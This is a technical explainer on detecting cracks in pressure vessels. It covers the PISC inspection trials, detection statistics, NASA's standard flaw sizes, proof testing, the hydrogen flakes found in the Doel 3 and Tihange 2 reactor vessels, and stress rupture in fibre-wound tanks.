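| Flaw | Height through the wall | Standard procedure | Alternative procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large flaw | 236 mm | 100% | 100% |
| Cluster of eight flaws | 148 mm | 38% | 89% |
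| Flaw 700 mm long | 69 mm | 100% | 100% |
| Short flaw | 50 mm | 89% | 92% |
| Small cluster | 50 mm | 30% | 80% |
| Shallow flaw | 17 mm | 40% | 80% |

The averages for these six are 66% and 90%. Bush's averages are lower, at 36% and 82%, because they also count members of the large cluster separately. The ASME rules treat flaws close together as one big flaw, so a team that found only a few members of a cluster could judge it acceptable. No team using the standard procedure correctly rejected the 148 mm cluster.

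On Bush's most optimistic reading of the standard results, inspectors would find a crack more than about 50 mm high at least 95% of the time. Even that estimate relies on interpolation, since the trial had no suitable flaws between 20 and 50 mm. Detection was also worse near the middle of the wall, where a smooth crack can reflect the sound away from the probe.

Some alternative procedures differed from the standard one only in recording echoes down to 20% of the reference, so the rules may have required inspectors to ignore useful evidence.

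### Fifty teams and 120 flaws

The second trial tested this on a larger scale. Crutzen's *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test* describes four steel assemblies with 120 flaws, most of them imitations of damage that occurs in service. Fifty teams from 15 countries inspected the assemblies over two and a half years, ending in September 1984. The organisers then cut them up to see what flaws they actually contained.

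Lowering the recording threshold from 50% to 20% of the reference improved both detection and correct rejection. But many harmless marks left by manufacture also produce echoes above 20%. Crutzen suggests using the lower threshold only where cracks matter most, such as the first 25 mm below the cladding (the stainless steel lining of a reactor vessel). In this region, a probe angled at 70° found many of the cracks that probes at 45° and 60° missed.

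The best teams combined several techniques on mechanised scanners and got nearly perfect results. Most of them needed several weeks to process the data. One team that inspected working reactors up to 20 times a year scanned a full nozzle assembly in less than an hour and still did well.

Measuring the flaws was harder than finding them. Inspectors were most likely to underestimate flaws of about the critical size, where such errors matter most. The most difficult case was a smooth, sharp-edged crack at least 25 mm high near the cladding. On the nozzle assembly, the best teams would have rejected every serious flaw if they had added 3 to 6 mm to each measured size. Teams using the ordinary ASME procedures would still have accepted some serious flaws because they had not detected them.

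Crutzen also criticises the calibration blocks. A drilled hole is round and reflects sound in many directions, so an inspector who can find one may still miss a smooth fatigue crack. Some teams had practised mainly on artificial flaws and did not believe their own instrument readings.

Inspectors probably did better in the trials than they would in a real plant, because most of the work took place in laboratories, without the heat, radiation and awkward access. On the other hand, many teams worked by hand where a plant would use automatic scanners. Later methods seem to have been better. Nuclear Engineering International reports that blind trials on a clad steel cylinder, about a decade after PISC II, generally had higher detection rates than the comparable PISC II trials.

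### From written procedures to tests of inspectors

Until the late 1980s, the American rules tried to make inspection reliable by prescribing it in detail, including the angles, the calibration blocks and the threshold for recording an echo. NRC's *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* explains why this approach lost support. PISC had shown that the minimum ASME procedure was unreliable, and inspectors in working plants had missed cracks large enough to leak. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory then wrote an improved procedure and trained teams to use it, but the teams did little better in blind tests.

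Inspectors also reported cracks that did not exist. Bush describes an EPRI trial in which five teams, chosen for their experience, inspected stainless steel pipes. They detected real stress corrosion cracks in 43 of 50 attempts but correctly identified them as cracks in only 28. In 23 of 90 cases, they reported a crack in a pipe sample that had none. A false call can lead to an unnecessary repair, and a bad repair weld may be more dangerous than the mark that prompted it.

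In 1989 ASME published Appendix VIII, which requires inspectors to demonstrate their skill on test pieces with known flaws. Their equipment and written procedure must pass as well. To pass, an inspector has to find enough of the flaws without making too many false calls.

According to NRC, the committee considered a test long enough to establish each inspector's probability of detection with high confidence, but decided it would need too many expensive test pieces. It instead chose a shorter test to screen out people who lacked the skill, and relied on separate training rules for the rest. The committee knew that some poor inspectors would pass and some good ones would fail.

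European regulators and plant owners added a written technical justification, in which the inspection company has to explain from physics why its method should detect the flaws that matter. The company then has to test the method on the most difficult cases. Crutzen and colleagues argue that the justification is needed because about 30 flaws in blind test pieces cannot rigorously prove what an inspection procedure can do.

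Qualification has not stopped inspectors from missing cracks. According to the NRC, inspectors missed stress corrosion cracks in a weld at the North Anna nuclear plant, and workers found five of them while preparing the weld for a layer of reinforcing metal.

### Showing 90% detection with 95% confidence

Many inspections give what engineers call hit-or-miss data, in which the inspector either reports a flaw or does not. To measure performance, the testers prepare specimens with cracks of many sizes, record each hit and miss, and fit a curve to the results. A common choice is

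probability of detection = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β × ln a))

Here a is the crack size, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve starts near zero for tiny cracks and rises towards 100% for large ones. A steep curve means a fairly clear boundary between the cracks inspectors miss and those they find.

The fitted curve is an estimate, so the testers also calculate how much lower the true curve could plausibly be. The "90/95" size is the crack size at which they can claim 90% detection with 95% confidence. It is larger than the size at which the fitted curve reaches 90%.

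A simpler demonstration uses 29 cracks of about the same size, and the inspector has to find every one. If the true probability of detection were exactly 0.9, the chance of doing this would be

0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

An inspector at that level would pass less than one time in 20, and a worse inspector would pass even less often. With 28 cracks the chance of passing is 0.052, just above the 0.05 limit, so the test uses 29. If the rules allow one miss, the inspector needs to find 45 out of 46 cracks.

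The table compares this demonstration with a shorter screening test, in which an inspector has to find at least eight cracks out of ten.

| True probability of detection | Chance of finding at least 8 of 10 | Chance of finding 29 of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | almost zero |
| 80% | 68% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 93% | 4.7% |
| 95% | 99% | 23% |
| 98% | over 99% | 56% |

The short test reliably rejects someone who is guessing, but about two thirds of inspectors with a true rate of 80% would pass it. Passing the longer test is strong evidence of an inspector's skill, but most inspectors with a true rate of 95% would fail it. Allowing repeated attempts weakens that evidence. An inspector with a true rate of exactly 90% has a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

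For safety, the crack size that matters is the largest an inspection might miss, because a crack of that size could remain in the vessel. Inspection companies like to advertise the smallest crack they have found, which can make a procedure seem much better than it is. In one PISC I plate, the standard procedure had a 75% chance of finding a flaw 4 mm high but only a 30% chance of finding the 50 mm cluster.

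The result also applies only to conditions like those of the demonstration. *Probability of Detection (PoD) curves*, from the British safety regulator HSE, warns that people often apply a curve measured on one thickness or shape to another, such as using pipe results for flat plates.

### Where NASA's standard flaw sizes came from

NASA assumes a part starts with a crack of the 90/95 size when it calculates how long the part will last. Its current standard, NASA-STD-5009B, lists a size for each common inspection method. The table gives the sizes for surface cracks in all but the thinnest metal.

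| Method | Half-circle crack | Long, shallow crack |
|---|---|---|
| Eddy current | 1.3 mm deep, 2.5 mm long | 0.5 mm deep, 5.1 mm long |
| Ultrasound | 1.7 mm deep, 3.3 mm long | 0.8 mm deep, 7.6 mm long |
| Dye penetrant | 1.9 mm deep, 3.8 mm long | 0.6 mm deep, 6.4 mm long |

In eddy current inspection, a coil induces small electric currents in the metal, and a crack disturbs them. In penetrant inspection, a dye seeps into cracks that are open at the surface and later shows where they are.

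A trained and certified inspector may rely on these sizes without taking an individual 90/95 test, so the sizes have to be large enough for nearly every inspector. The original aim was 95% of inspectors. Anyone who wants credit for finding smaller cracks has to demonstrate that ability.

Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)*, traced the sizes back to the Space Shuttle's 1974 fracture control plan, where they first appeared. They found that some of the sizes came from a 1973 analysis by an engineer named Bishop, who had combined data from detection trials by Shuttle contractors. People at NASA generally believed that all the sizes came from this analysis, but others came from undocumented engineering judgement or unidentified data. Bishop's method also made inspection look better than the data justified, and his analysis contained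 mathematical errors.

In most cases, the standard crack sizes do not meet their original aim when checked against the Shuttle data. NASA also had no agreed method for deriving a size for a new technique or updating an old size, so the team wrote a guidebook for future trials. NASA has used the sizes successfully on many programmes, which is some reassurance. But most parts probably have no crack close to the standard size, so a good service record is weak evidence of how often inspectors would find one.

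### A thin tank and a thick vessel

Whether a proof test or an inspection gives the better limit on crack size depends mainly on stress and toughness. Take a tank of hardened steel 3 mm thick, with an assumed toughness of 50 MPa√m. It works at a hoop stress of 800 MPa, and the maker tests it at 1.5 times that, or 1,200 MPa. For a half-circle crack Y is 0.713, so the screened crack size is

(1/π) × (50 / (0.713 × 1,200))² = 0.0011 m, or 1.1 mm

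The critical crack size at the working stress is 2.4 mm. The table compares the test with NASA's standard inspections. The last column uses the Paris law with an exponent of 3 and ignores the extra rise in K as a crack nears the far side of a thin wall.

| Evidence | Largest half-circle crack assumed to remain | Cycles to failure (proof test = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof test, toughness 50 | 1.1 mm | 100 |
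| Eddy current | 1.3 mm | 78 |
| Ultrasound | 1.7 mm | 43 |
| Proof test, toughness 65 | 1.8 mm | 31 |
| Dye penetrant | 1.9 mm | 27 |

If the toughness really is 50, the proof test finds smaller cracks than eddy current or ultrasound. If the analyst multiplies the toughness by 1.3 to get an upper bound, as Goyal and colleagues recommend, both inspection methods find smaller cracks than the test does. However, an inspector may miss up to one crack in ten at the size stated for each method.

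Inspection can be made more sensitive without harming the tank. A proof test that screened out every crack deeper than 0.5 mm would need a stress of about 1,770 MPa, which would probably ruin it. The Space Shuttle's orbiter had to fly many times, and according to an earlier history of the programme cited by Parker and colleagues, this reusable design required inspectors to find smaller flaws than a proof test could. For Apollo's pressure vessels, the first approach had been the proof test.

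If a vessel with a wall 200 mm thick is made of the same tough plate as in the ASME example, with a toughness of 200 MPa√m, and is tested at a stress of about 180 MPa, a crack would again have to be about 400 mm deep to make the vessel fail. That is twice the wall thickness, so passing the test puts no useful limit on crack depth. Oak Ridge's vessel V-7 held at a much higher stress with a flaw through most of its wall.

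Even the standard procedure in PISC I, which had at best a 95% chance of finding a crack more than 50 mm high, did better than this. The best teams in PISC II found nearly every flaw, although teams on average did worse on flaws less than 10 mm high. A 10 mm crack would break the vessel during the proof test only if the steel's toughness were below 32 MPa√m, which is very low for a pressure vessel steel.

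Inspecting a vessel like this also gives the position and approximate size of each crack found, so an engineer can calculate K for that crack and repeat the calculation if the steel later becomes more brittle. A proof test gives only an upper limit on crack size, which depends on the steel's toughness on the day of the test. This difference mattered in Belgium, where ultrasound revealed thousands of flaws in two reactor vessels that had passed their proof tests.

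### Using both

The proof test still covers things inspection can miss. It loads every weld at once, including those a probe cannot reach, and the result does not depend on anyone's interpretation of an echo. In PISC I, the teams' interpretation tended to worsen the results for five of the six serious flaws, although the effect was too small to be statistically certain. The proof test can also expose the wrong grade of steel or a wall that is too thin, even if there is no crack.

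The two methods work best in sequence. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 brittle tanks, and ten of them have a crack large enough to make them break in the test. If inspectors first find 90% of these cracks, the factory can repair or scrap nine tanks, and only one breaks in the test. The test keeps that tank out of service, and the inspection prevents nine other breaks, each of which could have damaged equipment or hurt someone.

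A second inspection after the test looks for cracks that grew without breaking the vessel. The load may also have stretched a tight crack open, so that dye can enter it or sound reflects from it more strongly. This does not always happen; in V-7, the torn strip closed again when the pressure fell.

Testers can also listen for cracks while the pressure rises. When a crack jumps forward or a hard particle near its tip breaks, it releases a small burst of sound into the metal, known as acoustic emission. Sensors fixed to the wall detect the burst, and the difference in arrival times shows where it came from. On a line between two sensors,

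distance from the midpoint = wave speed × time difference / 2

If the sound travels at 3,000 metres per second and reaches one sensor 0.2 milliseconds before the other, the source is 0.3 metres from the midpoint, closer to the sensor it reached first. Three or more sensors can locate a source on a surface. Inspectors then know where to look with ultrasound. A sudden increase in acoustic activity also gives the testers a reason to stop before the vessel breaks.

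The method uses the vessel's load history. Many metals stay nearly silent on reloading until the load exceeds its previous maximum. Engineers call this the Kaiser effect. If a vessel passed a test at 15 MPa when new, and one weld becomes noisy at 11 MPa in a retest years later, something at that weld has probably changed since the first test, even if the vessel passes again. In fibre-wound tanks, breaking fibres also make sound.

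Acoustic emission does not give the size of a crack, and leaks, rubbing supports and slipping bolts can produce signals similar to a crack's. Cracks in tough steel may tear too quietly for the sensors to pick out. A crack that does not grow during the test may make no noise, however large it is, so a quiet test of a thick, tough vessel is weak evidence that the wall is free of cracks.

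## Doel 3 and Tihange 2: thousands of flaws in reactor vessels that had passed their tests

In 2012 inspectors found thousands of flaws in the steel reactor vessels of two Belgian nuclear power plants, Doel 3 and Tihange 2, which had run for about 30 years. The flaws lay almost parallel to the vessel wall, where pressure hardly loads them, so the hydrostatic tests done when the vessels were new could not have exposed them. The operator had to use ultrasound and calculation to argue for restarting the reactors, and had to redo much of that work in 2014.

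### A search for something else

The two vessels have the same design and came from the same Dutch maker, Rotterdamsche Droogdok Maatschappij (RDM). *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015), a report by Belgium's nuclear regulator, FANC, describes how the operator, Electrabel, found flaws in both. In June 2012 Electrabel searched the Doel 3 vessel for cracks just under its stainless steel cladding, because a French plant had had them. It found none, but it did find several thousand other flaws in the steel behind the cladding. A scan of the whole wall in July showed more of them deeper in the steel. In September a similar scan of Tihange 2 found the same kind of flaw in smaller numbers.

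Each vessel is made of forged steel rings welded together. Two of them, the core shells, surround the nuclear fuel, and the nozzle shell above them carries the pipe connections. Electrabel's *Safety Case 2015* (2015) gives the number of flaws that the 2012 scans found in each ring.

| Ring | Doel 3 | Tihange 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nozzle shell | 11 | 0 |
| Upper core shell | 857 | 1,931 |
| Lower core shell | 7,205 | 80 |
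| Total | 8,073 | 2,011 |

Most of the flaws were in the inner half of the wall, and a typical one was 10 to 15 mm across. In the 2012 data, the widest was about 24 mm across, and some were as much as 100 mm below the surface. Both reactors stayed shut down while Electrabel tried to find out what the flaws were.

### Hydrogen flakes

The flaws were most likely hydrogen flakes, small flat cracks that form while a large piece of steel cools after casting or forging. Hot steel can hold much more hydrogen than cold steel, and in a thick piece some cannot escape in time. This hydrogen collects at specks of manganese sulphide, and its pressure splits the metal. Trapped hydrogen did similar damage to the tower at Union Oil's refinery, but there the hydrogen came from corrosion in service.

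The flakes form in ghost lines, which are thin bands of steel, left from the original ingot, that contain extra carbon and other elements. Forging leaves these bands running roughly along the wall. Electrabel measured the tilt of 152 flakes in pieces of VB395, a French steam generator shell that its maker rejected after finding flakes in it. On average, the flakes tilted about 4° from the surface. Only five tilted more than 10°, and the steepest tilted 15°.

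Flakes are a known hazard in heavy forgings, and a suitable heat treatment gives the hydrogen time to escape. FANC lists missing or inadequate heat treatment among the probable causes, along with the size of the ingots and their hydrogen content. A critical report published by Greens/EFA, a political group in the European Parliament, concludes that RDM did not carry out such a treatment and that the regulators had not known this. It also notes that the manufacturing records are incomplete.

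RDM checked the surface of the rings with a magnetic method before adding the cladding, and reported no flaws. FANC (2013) did not find this surprising, because the method detects only flaws at right angles to the surface. An ultrasonic scan of the forgings could have found the flakes that this check missed. According to Greens/EFA, the authorities never asked for the results of ultrasonic tests. Once the reactors were running, inspectors used ultrasound mainly on the welds, and nobody scanned the rest of the steel at Doel 3 until 2012.

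### Why pressure does not open a flake

The hoop stress pulls open a lengthwise crack that runs straight into the wall, but it acts almost along the faces of a flake. If the flake tilts away from the wall surface in the direction of the hoop stress, the stress that opens it is

opening stress = hoop stress × sin²(tilt)

One factor of sin(tilt) appears because only part of the force acts at right angles to the flake. The other appears because the tilted flake spreads that force over a larger area. For a circular crack inside the metal,

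K = (2/π) × opening stress × √(π × radius)

The table assumes a hydrostatic test that produces a hoop stress of 200 MPa, and a flake 15 mm across.

| Tilt from the wall surface | Opening stress | K from opening |
|---|---|---|
| 90° (straight into the wall) | 200 MPa | 20 MPa√m |
| 15° (steepest measured) | 13 MPa | 1.3 MPa√m |
| 4° (average) | 1 MPa | 0.1 MPa√m |

The stress intensity factor K grows with the square root of a crack's size, so a flake tilted at 15° would have to be more than 3 metres across to have the same K as a 15 mm crack running straight into the wall.

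The hoop stress also tends to slide one face of a tilted flake over the other. At 15° this sliding produces a K of about 6 MPa√m, more than the opening produces but still far below the 45 MPa√m used earlier for fairly brittle steel. The water pressure squeezes the wall from the inside, which helps hold the flake shut. The flakes don't leak, because they are buried in the steel. A vessel full of them can therefore pass a hydrostatic test without showing any sign of them.

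The danger would be much greater if flakes at different depths had joined up through the steel between them, because they would form a crack running across the wall. Electrabel searched for such links with probes angled at 45° and found no significant ones. Bel V, the regulator's technical subsidiary, considers this finding of prime importance in its *Safety Evaluation Report* (2015).

### The load test of 2013

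FANC nevertheless required a new pressure test of both vessels before it would let the reactors restart. Electrabel raised the pressure to 177.4 bar (17.7 MPa) at Doel 3 and 178.3 bar at Tihange 2. Both pressures were slightly above the design pressure and over 110% of the highest pressure in the reactors' most recent operating cycles.

The vessels would pass only if no crack started or grew. Sensors monitored acoustic emission, although they could locate a source only to within a sixth of the circumference. They recorded nothing that needed further investigation, and a specialist company hired to check the recordings agreed. Electrabel then scanned the three most heavily flawed rings again with ultrasound. The number of flaws, their sizes and the strength of their echoes matched the results from 2012.

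FANC said in advance that the test was meant to show that the vessels held no "unexpected condition", not to validate the calculations. This limited aim was sensible, because passing a test at 1.1 times the working pressure guarantees little room for growth even for a crack running straight into the wall. Passing shows even less about the flakes, because their stress intensity factor was about 6 MPa√m or lower and they would have stayed stable even if the steel had lost most of its toughness.

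The test also did not reproduce the most severe load, the tension near the inner surface when pumps inject cold water into the hot vessel after an accident has drained water from the reactor.

FANC allowed the restart in May 2013, and both reactors were running again in June. Electrabel agreed to heat and cool the vessels more slowly, and to keep the emergency water at Doel 3 at 30°C to reduce thermal shock. If cold water entered either vessel during operation, Electrabel would have to inspect that vessel again before restarting. It also had to finish a series of longer studies by the next refuelling, two of which produced unwelcome results.

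### More flaws, and larger ones

Electrabel checked its ultrasonic method by scanning a block of VB395 and then cutting open about 100 of its flakes to measure them. In February 2014 it reported that the scan had underestimated the size of a significant number of them, because the software had left out the parts of a flake that reflected sound weakly. The original settings could also miss some of the more steeply tilted flakes.

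Electrabel corrected the software, switched to a more sensitive probe for the first part of the wall and lowered the recording threshold to include weaker echoes. As in the PISC trials, the lower threshold revealed more flaws. The 2014 scans detected about 60% more than the 2012 scans, which would bring the total for both vessels to roughly 16,000. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which later reviewed the case, used a figure of 18,000. This higher figure probably includes small imperfections under the cladding, which Electrabel had decided to treat as flakes.

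The extra flaws lay in the same zones as the old ones. The average flaw size also went up, partly because the new procedure often merged several neighbouring flakes into one large flaw. To see whether any flaw had grown, Electrabel processed the 2012 and 2014 recordings with the same settings and found no change. Bel V welcomed this result but did not accept it as proof, because the reactors had run for less than a year between the two scans.

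### The steel that became too brittle

The second result was more serious. Neutrons from the fuel knock atoms out of place in the vessel wall, which over the years hardens the steel and raises its transition temperature. Engineers track this change with a reference temperature, RTNDT, which is based on the nil-ductility temperature.

In 2012 Electrabel had estimated RTNDT with a standard French formula and added 50°C in case the flakes raised it further. Tests on unirradiated steel from VB395 seemed to support this margin. The steel between the flakes had a transition temperature about 11°C higher than sound steel, and using a real flake as the starting crack added another 14°C. Electrabel allowed up to 17°C more for the greater sensitivity of the ghost-line zone to radiation. The total was 42°C, which was within the 50°C margin.

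Nobody had yet tested flaked steel after irradiation. In February 2014 Electrabel put samples of VB395 in a Belgian research reactor, where they received as many neutrons as a vessel wall would in more than 40 years. The samples became much more brittle than the formula predicted, even with the added margin. Electrabel shut down both reactors in March. According to Bel V, the findings invalidated the assessment in the 2012 safety case.

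The investigation involved more than 1,500 material tests. A second irradiation gave the same result, so the first was not a mistake. Samples taken between the flakes had become just as brittle as samples with a flake at the crack tip. Electrabel also found a remaining block of KS02, a German reactor flange rejected in 1971, and showed that its defects were hydrogen flakes too. After irradiation, this steel behaved as predicted. The flakes were therefore probably not the cause of the unexpected embrittlement.

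The cause remains unknown. Electrabel suggested that impurities might have gathered around hard particles in VB395, or that radiation had weakened its martensite. It regarded VB395 as an outlier because the records for the Belgian vessels showed none of the peculiarities in how VB395 was made.

Bel V thought this was likely but not well demonstrated. Steel from two of the less flawed rings at Doel 3 had behaved normally, but that did not rule out the problem in the lower core shell at Doel 3 or the upper one at Tihange 2, where most of the flakes were. Electrabel had no flaked steel from either vessel to test. The samples kept since manufacture came from parts of the rings far from the ghost lines.

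Electrabel dealt with the doubt by assuming that both vessels were as sensitive as VB395. Its new formula was

RTNDT = value when new + 10°C for ghost-line zones + normal radiation shift + extra shift seen in VB395 + margin for uncertainty

The 10°C was a late addition. FANC had asked nine international specialists to review the formula, and the International Expert Review Board's *Doel 3* (2015) records that eight of them accepted the method. The ninth argued that zones with many flakes probably also had a higher concentration of carbon and other elements, and so might have been less tough from the start. FANC partly agreed and sent the formula back. Electrabel's comparison of the six rings counts against the suspected link, since by its estimate the ring with the most flakes had the least uneven carbon content and the ring with none had the most uneven. Even so, adding 10°C was an easy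 way to cover the risk.

With all these terms included, the highest RTNDT after 40 years was 115°C at Doel 3 and 116°C at Tihange 2, below the limit of 132°C for this type of forging. The formula allows for the vessels embrittling as much as VB395 did, but no test could rule out that they embrittle more.

### The safety case, step by step

Electrabel still had to show that no flake would start to propagate. The ASME rules for judging flaws in nuclear plants assume damage that develops in service and were not written for thousands of closely spaced flakes, so Electrabel had to develop some of its own methods.

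1. **Grouping.** Two flakes close together can act as one larger crack. Electrabel drew a box around each flake or group of neighbouring flakes and replaced the contents with a single tilted, circular crack that filled the box.
2. **Acceptable size.** For each position and tilt, a computer model gave the largest crack that would meet the ASME safety margins during heating, cooling and accidents. The model used the toughness expected after irradiation.
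3. **Screening.** A crack passed if it was less than half the acceptable size. Its K was then at most 71% of the permitted value. More than 99.75% of the cracks passed.
4. **Closer study of the rest.** Electrabel modelled the remaining cases in more detail, with the flakes in a group as separate cracks. At Doel 3 the worst of them came to 32% of the acceptable size.
5. **Growth.** Electrabel calculated that fatigue could enlarge a flake by at most 3.2% at Doel 3 over the whole life of the vessel, and by less at Tihange 2. When it dropped one very cautious assumption, the 3.2% fell to 0.2%.
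6. **Overall strength.** Even with the flakes, the pressure at which the wall would collapse was more than 1.5 times the design pressure.

The calculated values of K were so low that most flakes would have been acceptable even in steel at the bottom of the ASME toughness curve, with the safety factor included. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL Evaluation of Electrabel Safety Cases for Doel 3 / Tihange 2*, 11 of the 18,000 flaws were exceptions. RTNDT could have been at least 80°C higher than estimated before any of those 11 failed the check.

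This is the best argument in the safety case. The strange behaviour of VB395 undermined the estimate of toughness, but the steel needed very little toughness for the flakes to remain stable. The argument depends on the ultrasonic evidence that the flakes are nearly parallel to the wall and not joined to each other.

### Could the flakes be growing?

In early 2015 two professors of materials science, Walter Bogaerts of KU Leuven and Digby Macdonald of the University of California, Berkeley, challenged the claim that only fatigue could enlarge the flakes. They argued that hydrogen from the reactor's cooling water could enter the steel. If it collected as gas inside the flakes, the rising pressure could force them open, whatever their tilt. The low K values in the safety case would then be misleading, because they came from loads on the wall and ignored pressure inside the flakes.

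FANC asked four Belgian professors to examine the idea. They heard both sides and consulted three outside specialists, two of whom Bogaerts had recommended. Electrabel replied that far too little hydrogen entered the steel from the water. It had also opened flakes in VB395 and found no significant hydrogen in them, but that shell had never been in service, so the result did not show the effect of 30 years of contact with reactor water. The professors asked Electrabel to show that its estimates of gas pressure during cooling were cautious, and to add that pressure to the stresses of an emergency shutdown. Electrabel submitted the results in October 2015.

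Bel V concluded that the vessels were unlikely to suffer from this kind of cracking. FANC went further and said it had ruled the mechanism out. Bel V's wording fits the evidence better, because the calculations were persuasive but the only direct comparison of the flakes covered less than a year of operation.

### Where did they come from, and can anyone be sure?

Other critics doubted that the flakes dated from manufacture, because the final factory checks had reported none. Greens/EFA's *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in the Belgian NPPS* (2016) points out that Electrabel itself said only that the flaws were "most likely" hydrogen flakes. If the flaws had appeared or grown during operation, they might continue to grow.

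The pattern of the flaws is good evidence against this. Their positions were unrelated to how many neutrons each part of the wall had received. The rings with the most flaws were those whose ingot size and hydrogen and sulphur content made flaking most likely. FANC accepted flaking as the explanation in 2013, but had conceded earlier that year that nobody could be certain without cutting up the vessels, which was not an option for reactors that might run again.

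A broader objection is that the case relied heavily on calculation. Electrabel did try to check its models against real metal. It stretched 25 mm thick bars of VB395 containing flakes tilted at 20°, steeper than any it had measured. At room temperature the bars lengthened by more than 5% before they broke, and they carried at least the load expected of their remaining sound metal. But the flakes made the steel less ductile, and the first safety case, Electrabel (2013), calls the loss in one test significant. In two bending tests at −130°C, the bars broke at loads well above what the models had predicted.

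FANC also commissioned Oak Ridge to repeat the main calculations with different software. Only four flaws failed the first check under the normal ASME limit, which is less strict than Electrabel's screening rule, and all four failed in simulated accidents that involved a loss of cooling water. Three of them passed when Oak Ridge allowed for warm prestress, and the fourth passed when Oak Ridge modelled it more realistically.

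Oak Ridge National Laboratory found no mistakes in the safety case. This strongly supports the calculations of K, especially because the two teams used different methods. But FANC had not asked Oak Ridge to review the ultrasonic inspection, so both teams started from the same map of the flaws. Oak Ridge also did not repeat the fatigue or collapse calculations, although it considered them reasonable. It had done other calculations for Electrabel in 2012, so it was not entirely new to the case.

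### Restart and closure

On 12 November 2015 FANC allowed both reactors to run until they were 40 years old. Electrabel had to scan the core shells again at the end of the next operating cycle, and then at least every three years. Repeated scans with one fixed procedure check for growth much better than the load test did, because they would show a flake getting larger long before it could weaken the wall. By November 2015 Electrabel was also keeping the emergency water at Doel 3 above 40°C.

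Doel 3 closed in 2022 and Tihange 2 in 2023, the years set by Belgium's 2003 law on phasing out nuclear power, which was passed nine years before anyone found the flaws. Because the vessels no longer have to hold pressure, engineers could cut samples from the flaked rings and test them, which could settle where the flaws came from and whether radiation had made the steel as brittle as VB395.

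## Fibre-wound gas tanks: failures that a proof test cannot rule out

Fibre-wound gas tanks have no comparable flaw that engineers can rescan for growth, as they could with the flakes at Doel and Tihange. A composite overwrapped pressure vessel (COPV) can hold a steady pressure safely for months or years and then burst without warning, a failure engineers call stress rupture. A knock during assembly can also weaken a tank that has already passed its proof test. Such damage may have caused the loss of a Starship upper stage in June 2025.

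### How the winding carries the load

Each Space Shuttle orbiter had up to 24 COPVs, holding helium and nitrogen at up to 5,000 psi (34 MPa). *Composite Overwrapped Pressure Vessels (COPV)*, by Kezirian, Johnson and Phoenix, describes a titanium liner 2.6 mm thick inside an approximately 19 mm winding of Kevlar (a strong synthetic fibre) and epoxy resin. The liner kept the gas in but carried only 20 to 30% of the load. Using these tanks instead of all-metal ones saved 752 pounds (341 kg) per orbiter.

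The first pressurisation stretches the liner permanently. When the pressure is released, the winding springs back and squeezes the liner, much as the surrounding skin squeezed the Comet's window corners. On the Shuttle's tanks, this first pressurisation was also the proof test.

A single strand of the winding can contain 12,000 fibres, some weaker than others. As the pressure rises, the weakest fibres break, and the resin passes their load to their neighbours. If enough fibres break close together, the rest cannot carry the load, and the tank bursts. The winding's strength depends on how many of these scattered breaks happen to lie near each other, whereas in a metal wall an engineer can calculate how one crack grows from a known starting size. A proof test therefore cannot give a screened crack size for the winding.

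### Why a steady load can break it

Parker and Prosser (2026), in *Mechanics Leading to Stress Rupture Failure*, explain for NASA why time matters in a carbon-fibre tank. Carbon fibres do not slowly stretch under a steady load, but the resin relaxes, and the load it was carrying moves to the fibres. The effect is small. In their example, fibres fill 60% of the winding and have a stiffness of 291 GPa, compared with 5.69 GPa for the resin. The resin's share of the load at the start is

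(0.4 × 5.69) / (0.6 × 291 + 0.4 × 5.69) = 1.3%

Even if the resin ends up carrying nothing, the stress in the fibres rises by only 1.3%.

Real tanks stretch more than this because their fibres run in several directions and some of them break. Researchers measured the strain in 17 carbon tanks for 58 days and extrapolated an average increase of 3.3% over ten years. A tank of this design would therefore fail under steady pressure only if that pressure was already about 97% of its own strength. The resin relaxes fastest at first, which would explain why most failures in such experiments come soon after the tank reaches full pressure.

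Kevlar is a polymer, and heat can slowly break the stressed molecules in its fibres, so a Kevlar tank can keep getting weaker long after the resin has relaxed.

### The chance of surviving

NASA's traditional model gives the chance that a tank fails, because nobody can calculate when a particular tank will. It uses the Weibull distribution, a standard way to describe the scatter in strength and lifetime of things that break. Murthy and Phoenix (2009), in *Designing of a Fleet-Leader Program for Carbon Composite Overwrapped Pressure Vessels*, give it for a tank under constant stress:

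chance of failure by time t = 1 − e^(−x^β), where x = (t / t_ref) × S^ρ

- S is the stress ratio, the fibre stress at operating pressure divided by the fibre stress at burst.
- t_ref is a reference time in hours, roughly how long a tank would last if its fibres stayed at their burst stress.
- ρ (rho) sets how fast life shortens as stress rises. If ρ is 24, raising the stress by 10% shortens life about tenfold.
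- β (beta) sets how the risk changes with age. Above 1, the risk per hour rises as the tank gets older, and below 1 it falls.

For Kevlar tanks, Murthy and Phoenix use t_ref = 1.3 hours, ρ = 24 and β = 1.67. If a tank stays at a stress ratio of 0.5 for ten years (87,600 hours), then x = (87,600 / 1.3) × 0.5^24 = 0.0040 and x^1.67 = 0.0001, so the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000. At a stress ratio of 0.6, x is 0.32 and the chance of failure is 14%.

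The table compares this tank with a carbon one, using one of their sets of values for carbon (t_ref = 1 hour, ρ = 120, β = 0.25).

| Stress ratio | Kevlar, 1 year | Kevlar, 10 years | Carbon, 1 year | Carbon, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 470,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 110 million | 1 in 62 million |
| 55% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 6.4 million | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 60% | 1 in 315 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 470,000 | 1 in 260,000 |

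Only about 2% of a Kevlar-wound tank's ten-year failure risk falls in the first year, so surviving that year gives little reassurance about the rest. Carbon-wound tanks face more than half of their ten-year risk in the first year, so a tank that survives it is past the most dangerous period.

The carbon figures are much less certain. Murthy and Phoenix also give values for one particular carbon fibre, based on very limited data (t_ref = 0.001 hours, ρ = 72, β = 0.35). These values give a ten-year risk of 1 in 64,000 at a stress ratio of 50%, about a thousand times the risk in the table.

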